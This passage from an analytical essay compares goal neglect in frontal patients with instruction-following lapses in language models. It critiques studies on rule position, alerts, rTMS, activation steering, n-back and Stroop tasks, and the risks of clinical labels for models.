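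SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, uses conversations of 50 turns. Accuracy on a single rule fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last. When the user replaced a rule partway through, accuracy returned to its original level and then declined faster than before. If the total length of the conversation were the problem, accuracy on the new rule should have started low. The recovery is consistent with a limit based on distance from the rule, but a model that gives more weight to recent messages would behave the same way.

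People in the letter-monitoring task show nearly the opposite pattern, in that they neglect the instruction at the start but rarely fail after a first success. Hearing the dot instructions last didn't help people follow them either. The groups were small, but the result gives no reason to expect people to share the models' advantage for rules near the end.

Models also differ in how they respond to position. In another study that Kutomanov summarises, models had to include a list of words in a text. GPT-4 more often included words from early in the list, while the smaller Llama 3 8B more often included late ones. A position effect in one model is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

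### Comparing alerts with position

The support chatbot could receive both treatments. An alert might read, "Check your instructions before you answer." A control message of the same length would contain a request to ignore it, like the control texts in the trial by Gracey and colleagues. In other conversations, the experimenter would move the ban on numbered lists from the top of the prompt to just before the customer's question.

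Three explanations of why the chatbot breaks the rule predict different results:

| Change | Rule is available but inactive | Rule is too far from the reply | Other rules compete with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | Helps | Little effect | May help |
| Move the rule nearer the end | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Replace related inactive rules with neutral text | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

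The alert could also make the chatbot write more cautiously in general, and cautious replies might happen to contain fewer numbered lists. The experimenter therefore has to try the alert in prompts without the ban as well. Let *C* be the share of replies without a numbered list. The first subscript is 1 if the prompt contains the ban and the second is 1 if it contains the alert:

$$A = (C_{11} - C_{10}) - (C_{01} - C_{00})$$

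Suppose the alert raises the share from 80 to 92 per cent when the ban is present, and from 20 to 24 per cent when it is absent. The alert's effect on following the rule is then 12 − 4 = 8 points.

An alert's effect on a model would still be ambiguous. The alert is a new instruction close to the reply, so it may work by indicating which instructions deserve priority. Kruthof's checkpoints, which asked models to go back over the brief, have the same ambiguity, and they helped some models much more than others. If an alert worked only when the customer had asked for something that conflicted with the ban, that would suggest it worked by changing priority. If it also worked with an ordinary router question, that would be better evidence that the rule had been inactive.

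### Reasoning, corrections and smaller jobs

Letting a model reason before it answers often improves instruction-following, as Xu and colleagues found with Qwen3.5. This may help because the model works out how to satisfy the rules. It may also help simply by repeating a rule closer to the reply, as when the model first writes "I must not use a numbered list."

An experimenter could separate these by editing the reasoning. One version would keep everything except the sentence about lists, and another would keep only that sentence. If the sentence alone produced most of the improvement, reasoning would be working largely as a reminder.

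This would also allow a comparison with Luria's patient who said "I must raise my hand!" and left it where it was, and with the healthy adults in the letter task who recovered after stating the rule once. A model would look more like the patient if it wrote down the ban on numbered lists and then immediately produced one, and more like those adults if it almost always obeyed a rule after writing it down.

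Corrections also need careful wording, because one like "You used a numbered list, which is against your rules" repeats the rule next to the new reply. A message like "Your last reply broke one of your rules" makes the model identify the mistake without that reminder. The experimenter should sometimes send this second message after replies that broke no rules, because a model may change its format whenever a user complains.

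Splitting a job into two requests is harder to interpret because it reduces both instruction load and execution load. If the chatbot supplies the facts in one request and formats them in another, each request involves fewer rules and less work. Grouping the rules within a single prompt is a better test of competition because the rules and the work stay the same.

Bhandari and Duncan cite two human findings that favour grouping. Frontal patients remember a list of words better when the experimenter sorts it into categories. Young children who keep sorting cards by the old rule do better when the two features, such as colour and shape, appear in separate places. But in Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, sorting 20 rules by category lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy. This is only weak evidence that people and models differ, because the human tasks were nothing like following 20 formatting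 rules, and some of those rules contradicted each other however they were arranged.

### Stimulating the left frontal lobe

Testing a mechanism directly means interfering with its parts. In people, researchers can do this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil on the scalp sends magnetic pulses into the brain tissue below. Fast repeated pulses generally make the tissue more excitable, and slow ones make it less so.

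Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, applied rapid magnetic pulses to the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 26 healthy adults aged 19 to 35. Each person had two sessions on separate days and did the letter-monitoring task after each. In one session, they received 1,600 pulses over 20 minutes. In the other, the researchers ran the same programme with only the edge of the coil touching the scalp, which made the same noise but did not stimulate the brain.

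Stimulation had no significant overall effect (p = .281), but its effect differed between switch trials, in which the sign meant changing sides, and stay trials (p = .01). On switch trials, people with higher scores on a test of fluid reasoning gained more (p = .007). Arabacı and colleagues conclude that stimulation reduces goal neglect, mainly in people with high fluid ability, perhaps because they have spare capacity.

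The individual scores cast doubt on this conclusion. Average accuracy on switch trials was 88 per cent after real stimulation and 87 per cent after the sham. Nine people did better after real stimulation, nine did worse and eight scored the same. Of the 11 people with the highest reasoning scores, seven did better and one did worse, while of the seven with the lowest, none did better and five did worse. Stimulation may have helped the high scorers about as much as it harmed the low scorers, or the pattern may be due to chance.

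These people also showed little neglect for stimulation to reduce. Neglect should cause errors mainly on switch trials, but after sham stimulation they did slightly better on switch trials (87 per cent) than on stay trials (83 per cent). Their average on stay trials was lower after real stimulation (76 per cent), but not significantly. If stimulation increased a scarce resource, one might also expect it to help most in people with low fluid ability, who neglect rules most often.

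The experiment still has a better causal design than a comparison between patients and healthy people, because each participant served as their own control. But the researchers located the target by measuring the scalp rather than by using brain scans, and participants may have noticed that only one session produced a sensation. The experiment gives tentative evidence that this region affects performance on the task, but almost no evidence about how frontal damage causes neglect.

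Gracey and colleagues describe an imaging study in which random alerts reduced activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but did not improve performance on a sustained-attention task. The study's researchers inferred that the alerts had taken over part of the job of keeping the goal active. That is reasonable, but lower activity could also mean that people were paying less attention.

### Interfering with a model's parts

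Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a model than in a patient. They can remove an attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then check which behaviour changes. They can also copy a head's output from one run into another, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did when they transferred a programming goal from Python to C++.

A third method, steering, adds something to the model's internal activity. The experimenter runs many prompts with the ban on numbered lists and many without it, and records the list of numbers *h* that the network computes at a certain layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction *v*, and the experimenter adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

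$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with ban}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without ban}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger *α* gives a stronger push. If the push makes the chatbot avoid numbered lists, *v* can influence the behaviour. But a weak *v* may not have caused the original failures, since a strong enough push in a direction that discourages lists would work whatever the cause. To show that it did, the experimenter would also need to find that *v* was weaker just before the chatbot broke the rule than just before it obeyed, and that restoring *v* to its usual strength was enough to make the chatbot obey.

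Steering with *v* works like a reminder because *v* carries the content of the rule. A closer equivalent of an alert would increase attention to the instructions as a whole. If $s_i$ is the score that a head gives to token *i* before it calculates the attention weights, the experimenter can multiply the instructions' share by a factor *β*:

$$w_i' = \frac{\beta_i e^{s_i}}{\sum_j \beta_j e^{s_j}}$$

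Here $\beta_i$ is *β* for tokens in the instructions and 1 for all others. If the instructions originally receive 2 per cent of a head's attention, a *β* of 5 raises that to about 9 per cent. This avoids the main problem with written alerts because it doesn't add text or move any rules. But it may also strengthen the inactive rules along with the relevant one, so the rules could still compete.

### What would count as a match

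The most convincing result would be damage that selectively reproduces goal neglect. Afterward, the model or person should still be able to state the rule (*R*) and follow it when it is the only one (*S*), but should follow it less often when there are many inactive rules (*L*). Equally extensive damage elsewhere should not have this effect.

General damage is easy to mistake for selective damage. Suppose the chatbot initially obeys the ban 99.5 per cent of the time when it is the only rule and 80 per cent of the time under load. If removing some heads lowers the log odds of obeying by 1 in both conditions, the rates fall to 98.7 and 60 per cent. Performance seems to collapse only under load, although the damage was the same in both conditions. The experimenter should compare log odds and include a single rule that the undamaged chatbot also obeys only 80 per cent of the time. The questions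 about the rule also need to be hard enough for *R* to fall.

Failing to find selective damage would be less informative. Sen Sharma and colleagues had to disconnect about twice as many heads as the number that encoded the goal before performance fell sharply, so models can evidently send the same information by several routes. Brains may also compensate for damage, but patients have had months or years to adapt to an injury, while an altered model has had no time to adapt. Researchers can therefore directly compare the pattern of impairment in patients and models, but not its size.

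None of the closest experiments shows this pattern. Sen Sharma and colleagues interfered with a model's goals but did not compare one rule with many inactive ones. Arabacı and colleagues used a single set of instructions and tried to improve performance rather than impair it. Woolgar and colleagues linked damage in the multiple-demand network to lower fluid intelligence, not to neglect under load.

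In people, slow magnetic pulses would be a safer and more controlled substitute for a lesion. Healthy adults would first learn either the three feature-match rules or those three plus a cancelled fourth. If pulses over the multiple-demand network increased neglect mainly in the four-rule group, and pulses elsewhere did not, researchers could look for the same pattern in a model.

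## How do comparisons between models and patients mislead?

A neuropsychologist can learn a lot from a person's very low score on a clinical test, because only a few things usually make people do that badly. Many more things can lower a model's score, including some that hardly affect people, such as small changes in the wording of the instructions. Researchers who overlook this may diagnose a human-like deficit in a model that is failing for another reason. Researchers can also dismiss a real similarity because the model isn't human.

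### A memory limit or the wrong task?

In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. It is a common test of working memory because the person has to keep updating a list of recent letters. In 2024 Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its working-memory capacity was about three, apparently much like a person's.

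In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) gave the same lists of letters to GPT-3.5 and seven other models. Each model had to name the two letters it was comparing, as in "h and t are different", so a wrong answer showed which letters it had compared. On 1-back, all eight models picked the right letter essentially every time. On 2-back, the four weakest picked it only 9 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 99 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

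The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always compared each letter with the one just before it, which is the 1-back task, instead of with the one two back. Given the letters t, z, t, h, it should have compared the third letter with the first, but it answered "t and z are different". Even with corrections after each short example, it never got two examples right in a row in ten attempts. An experimenter would conclude that a person who did this had misunderstood the task.

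Hu and Lewis also tested understanding more directly. They gave a model the instructions for *n*-back, followed by answers that would be correct for *m*-back, and calculated how probable the model made those answers:

$$P_{n,m} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(x_{t-m} \mid I_n,\; x_{\le t},\; a^{(m)}_{<t}\right)$$

Here $I_n$ stands for the instructions, $x_t$ for the letter at step *t* and $a^{(m)}$ for the earlier *m*-back answers. If a model has understood the task, $P_{n,m}$ should be highest when *m* equals *n*. In Qwen 1.5 14B, $P_{2,1}$ was higher than $P_{2,2}$, even after a 24-letter worked example. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, favoured the right task only after the worked example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured it with the instructions alone.

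Gemma also began each 2-back list correctly but shifted towards 1-back answers about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into its earlier replies, it gave more of them afterwards, whereas correct answers had a weaker effect on later ones. GPT-3.5's score of 51 per cent therefore probably averages doing the right task at first and the wrong one later. This looks more like goal neglect than a full memory, although nobody asked the models to state the rule. Even that comparison would need care, because people don't do the task with a transcript of their own mistakes in front of them.

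The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, could go well beyond 3-back. After graded examples that started at 1-back, it judged 90 per cent of letters correctly at 8-back and 9-back and 85 per cent at 10-back. Without them, it scored 83, 78 and 72 per cent. These figures overstate its ability, because only 8 of the 24 letters in each list were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67 per cent.

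The share of letters the model retrieved correctly is a stricter measure, and it was 72 per cent at 10-back with the graded examples. This figure seems to include the first ten letters in each list, for which the right answer was "none". If the model got all of those right, it found the right letter for about half of the other 14. A three-item memory couldn't do that, but the gradual decline is still compatible with some kind of limit.

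Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, later proposed that the attention mechanism itself causes such a limit, and trained simple transformers on the task to test this. This is a better way to look for a limit, since a model trained directly on a task can't misread its instructions. But it doesn't show that the original interpretation of GPT-3.5's score was correct.

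### Reading words instead of naming colours

The Stroop task is closer to goal neglect, because Kane and Engle use it to study lapses in people who know that they should name the ink colour. In June 2026 several news outlets reported that leading AI models had collapsed on it. The reports were based on *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* by Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), which appeared as a preprint more than a year before the journal PNAS Nexus published it. The researchers showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of up to 40 words and asked for each word's ink colour.

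When no word matched its ink, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 per cent in lists of 10, 22 per cent in lists of 20 and 15 per cent in lists of 40. These figures come from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, which quotes the published paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 per cent with 20 words and 24 per cent with 40. People stay about 95 per cent accurate for as long as an hour. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, the models got almost none of the mismatched ones right, according to the journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*. Some news reports gave 1 and 10 per cent as the scores for 40 mismatched words, but those figures probably come from the mixed lists.

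Patel and colleagues blame a lack of top-down control. Patel argues in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that a person's goal can suppress an automatic response such as reading, while a transformer can only give that response less weight. Two control conditions rule out some simpler explanations. The models named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, so they could identify the colours. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they also read the words almost perfectly when asked to, so the images weren't too crowded.

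Other results fit the explanation less well. Patel's own thread about the preprint, suketupatel.bsky.social (2025), gives accuracies of 57 to 75 per cent for mismatched colour words and 75 per cent for neutral office words. A word like "stapler" doesn't name a colour, so much of the loss seems to come from the presence of words rather than a conflict between two colours. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that accuracy also dropped somewhat at 40 words when every word matched its ink. A failure to suppress reading can't explain that drop, because reading a matching word gives the right answer.

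One simpler explanation is that models represent colours more weakly than words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. When shown a colour word printed in a different colour, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8 per cent of the time, but the right caption for the ink only about 20 per cent of the time. With the letters scrambled into a nonword, it chose the right ink caption about 78 per cent of the time. CLIP writes no reply and has no instruction to keep following, so it can produce a Stroop effect without losing track of a goal.

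Teker and colleagues then examined the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent images. Adding different words to coloured images made their representations much less alike, while adding different colours to images of words had a smaller effect. Shifting a representation in a direction associated with a word reliably changed which caption CLIP matched to the image. Colour directions were far less effective. This is good evidence about CLIP, but GPT-4o and Claude may represent images differently.

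Weak representation of colour also doesn't explain why longer lists are harder. The drift in the n-back task suggests that weak representation could cause a first mistake, where the model reads a word instead of naming its colour, and that the model may then imitate this mistake in the rest of its reply. An experimenter could test this by asking for the colour of only the thirtieth word in a list of 40. If accuracy recovered, the model's own earlier answers would be a likely cause of the errors. If it stayed low, the problem would more likely lie in how the model represents a crowded image.

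The wording of the question also greatly affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour of single mismatched words correctly 31 per cent of the time when told to ignore the written word, but 60 per cent with a shorter question that didn't mention it. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. If a fixed limit in the architecture caused the errors, accuracy shouldn't depend so much on phrasing, at least for single words.

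Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same task. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, they tested 47 models on 4,410 questions based on the Stroop task and similar tests. Mismatches lowered accuracy throughout, but generally by less in larger models. On the hardest mismatched items, larger models fell below chance while smaller ones stayed at chance. Wang and colleagues compare this to people who have very little time to respond, and conclude that human-like cognitive control has emerged in these models.

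That conclusion also goes too far. A model scores below chance when it systematically chooses the distractor, and any system that reads well but handles colour badly would do that. The comparison also treats a larger model like a person with more time, although a larger model has usually had different training too. One team interpreted the models' errors as missing control and the other as human-like control, partly because neither could tell from accuracy alone how the models reached their answers.

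The results are also getting old. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements, but those models are no longer current. GPT-5 did the task without errors when it wrote and ran code. Patel says that using code or step-by-step reasoning defeats the purpose of the test, as it would if a person blurred their vision, but adds that the researchers are "not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task".

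It is reasonable to exclude code in a test of what attention can do unaided, but excluding reasoning is harder to justify in a comparison with frontal patients. Luria thought that healthy people control their actions partly through inner speech, and written reasoning is the closest thing a model has to inner speech.

### What clinical labels add

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that researchers increasingly describe language models in human terms. They accept that such terms are often useful, but argue that the terms come with assumptions, such as that researchers should evaluate models with tests meant for people.

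One example is "computational split-brain syndrome", the term *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) uses for models that explain a procedure correctly and then get it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, correctly explained how to compare decimals but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In real split-brain patients, a surgeon has cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy. Each half still works but can't easily share information with the other.

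Zhang compares the models to patients who can describe actions they can't perform. That description fits Luria's office worker better than it fits someone with a split brain, and Zhang tested no patients of either kind.

The main evidence for separate pathways comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the method, a calculation such as "56 × 76 = 4256", and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. The model's representations of the explanations formed one group, while those of the calculations and the sentences were closer to each other.

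This shows that the model represents explanations differently from answers, which isn't surprising, since the sums and sentences both contained the result and the explanations used different words. To show that the model's knowledge of a method is disconnected from its calculations, Zhang would have needed to change its representation of the method and find that the calculations stayed the same. Zhang also reports that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, such as splitting 23 × 17 into 23 × 10 and 23 × 7. If knowing how to multiply were cut off from doing it, writing down the method shouldn't help.

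Part of the theoretical argument is wrong, too. Zhang says that a transformer can't multiply in a single pass because multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that multiplying whole numbers is inside that class. The claimed impossibility therefore doesn't follow, although a given model may still not have learned to multiply. Zhang also deliberately left out tools and explicit reasoning, which current models use to do long calculations reliably. Some older models did fail on the 9.11 example, but this isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

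de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, have much more data behind their label. They tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All of them could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. The models also beat people at remembering items while checking sums. But repeating digits from the prompt is only copying, and "strong memory" may mean little more than that. Reversing the digits was harder. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

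The study used two tests of control. One was the flanker task, in which a person responds to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignores the letters around it. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), reports that the models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response. When the letters called for different responses, the models' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 93 to 96 per cent in people.

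With only two possible responses, the models performed close to chance. A model that couldn't ignore the outer letters should have given the wrong response nearly every time. The researchers acknowledge that the models may not have understood "centre". Models also often read several letters as one token, which would make the middle letter hard to pick out even for a model with perfect control.

The other test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which clinicians often give to frontal patients. The person must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and adjust when the rule changes without warning. People sort about 70 to 80 per cent of the cards correctly. The models sorted 27 to 44 per cent correctly and often kept using the previous rule after it had changed, which is the classic error of frontal patients.

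The apparent similarity is weakest for Gemma 2 9B. It followed the current rule 27 per cent of the time, the previous rule 36 per cent and neither 36 per cent. A model that picked one of the three features at random would do about the same, so there is no reason to think that it was stuck on the old rule. Qwen2-7B was more systematic. It followed the current rule 44 per cent of the time, the previous rule 50 per cent and neither 6 per cent. But none of the models improved with practice on a rule, so they may never have worked out the rules, which would be a different problem from that of a patient who learns a rule and can't give it up.

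De Langis and colleagues later also tested two small reasoning models, with 8 billion parameters each. Reasoning helped with the flanker task but not with card sorting. Results from models this small provide little evidence about whether the largest current models have weak control.

Test norms can mislead in the same way. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* reports how four models did on Italian tests of frontal function. GPT-3.5 did poorly at estimating unfamiliar quantities, while its successor GPT-4 scored in the normal range. Llama 2 scored below the 5th percentile on part of a test of metaphors and idioms. A score that low would suggest brain damage in an Italian patient. But Llama 2 learned mostly from English text, and a clinician wouldn't diagnose brain damage in an English speaker who failed to understand Italian idioms.

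### Dismissing a real similarity

It would be just as wrong to conclude that models and people can't fail alike. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways researchers judge models unfairly by human standards. Their argument depends on the difference between performance, or how well a system does on a task, and competence, or what it could do under ideal conditions. Psychologists accept that a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study models tend to question whether a model's successes show competence, but not whether its failures show a lack of it.

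The first bias, called auxiliary oversight, is overlooking an incidental cause of failure. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen.

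Putting a test in the form of a question can make it harder for a model. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask the model which sentence is better. The same problem could affect tests of whether models notice when they break rules. The models in Kruthof's study never marked a constraint as broken, but the checklist required them to report failures as well as detect them.

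The distinction between performance and competence is awkward to apply to goal neglect, however, because goal neglect is by definition a failure of performance. Millière and Rathkopf count interference from a competing process as an incidental factor that can hide competence, but for someone studying neglect, that interference may be what needs explaining. At least on Kane and Engle's theory, a habit of writing numbered lists that overrides the support chatbot's ban on them is part of the failure to be explained, whereas an output limit that cuts off a reply is incidental on any view.

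The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it works differently from a person. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if its method is unlike the human one. Likewise, a model that rereads its instructions at every step could share a functional limit with a person who has to remember them. But saying that their mechanisms differ isn't chauvinism if the question is about mechanisms.

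Researchers can also overestimate people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other species and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Healthy adults in Duncan and colleagues' study neglected 28 per cent of their rules, yet a model that breaks a quarter of its rules may look hopeless when compared with an imaginary person who follows them all.

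The mixed Stroop lists may contain an overlooked similarity between models and people. The models did worse on mismatched words when some of the other words matched, the direction Kane and Engle's theory predicts for people. Patel and colleagues instead present the models' near-zero scores as a sign of how much models differ from people. The effect is vastly larger in the models, and its cause may be different.

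### Checks before making a diagnosis

Hu and Lewis test whether a model has understood a task by asking which instructions would make its wrong answers correct. The same test works for rules. Suppose the support chatbot is told not to use numbered lists in answers about routers, but it uses them for routers and never for billing. It may have applied the ban to the wrong topic, which would be a misunderstanding. If it uses numbered lists for both topics about as often as it does without the ban, neglect becomes more plausible.

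People and models should get the same materials, and people should get no practice or feedback that the models lack. But using the same procedure for both isn't always fair. When Hu and Lewis taught Llama 3.1 70B the 3-back task through short examples with feedback, as experimenters do with people, its accuracy fell from 93 to 62 per cent. It is best to run both the human procedure and one that suits the model, and report the results of each.

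Comparisons also need several wordings of each prompt. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of each prompt and found that rewording could reverse which of two models did better. For Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a lead of at least ten percentage points became an equally large deficit about 16 per cent of the time.

The experiment should also include a condition in which the analogy could fail, and *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests one for the Stroop task. People do better on a mismatched word if the word before it was also mismatched, apparently because the first conflict makes them exert more control. If a model showed no such improvement, that would count against the idea that it controls conflict as people do. An improvement would be weaker evidence in favour, because a correct answer to the previous word also shows the model which feature to report, but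 only if that word was mismatched.

Researchers should describe a failure before naming it. "GPT-4o named 15 per cent of ink colours correctly in lists of 40 mismatched words" is a result that others can check on newer models and explain in different ways, whereas "deficient executive control" already contains an explanation. Calling a failure a syndrome claims even more, because a syndrome is a set of signs that tend to occur together. To justify the word, researchers would have to show that models that revert to reading colour words also tend to keep applying old sorting rules and neglect instructions they can state. De Langis and colleagues found that all six of their models scored below people on both the flanker task and card sorting, but they did not test the models on the Stroop task or for neglected instructions.
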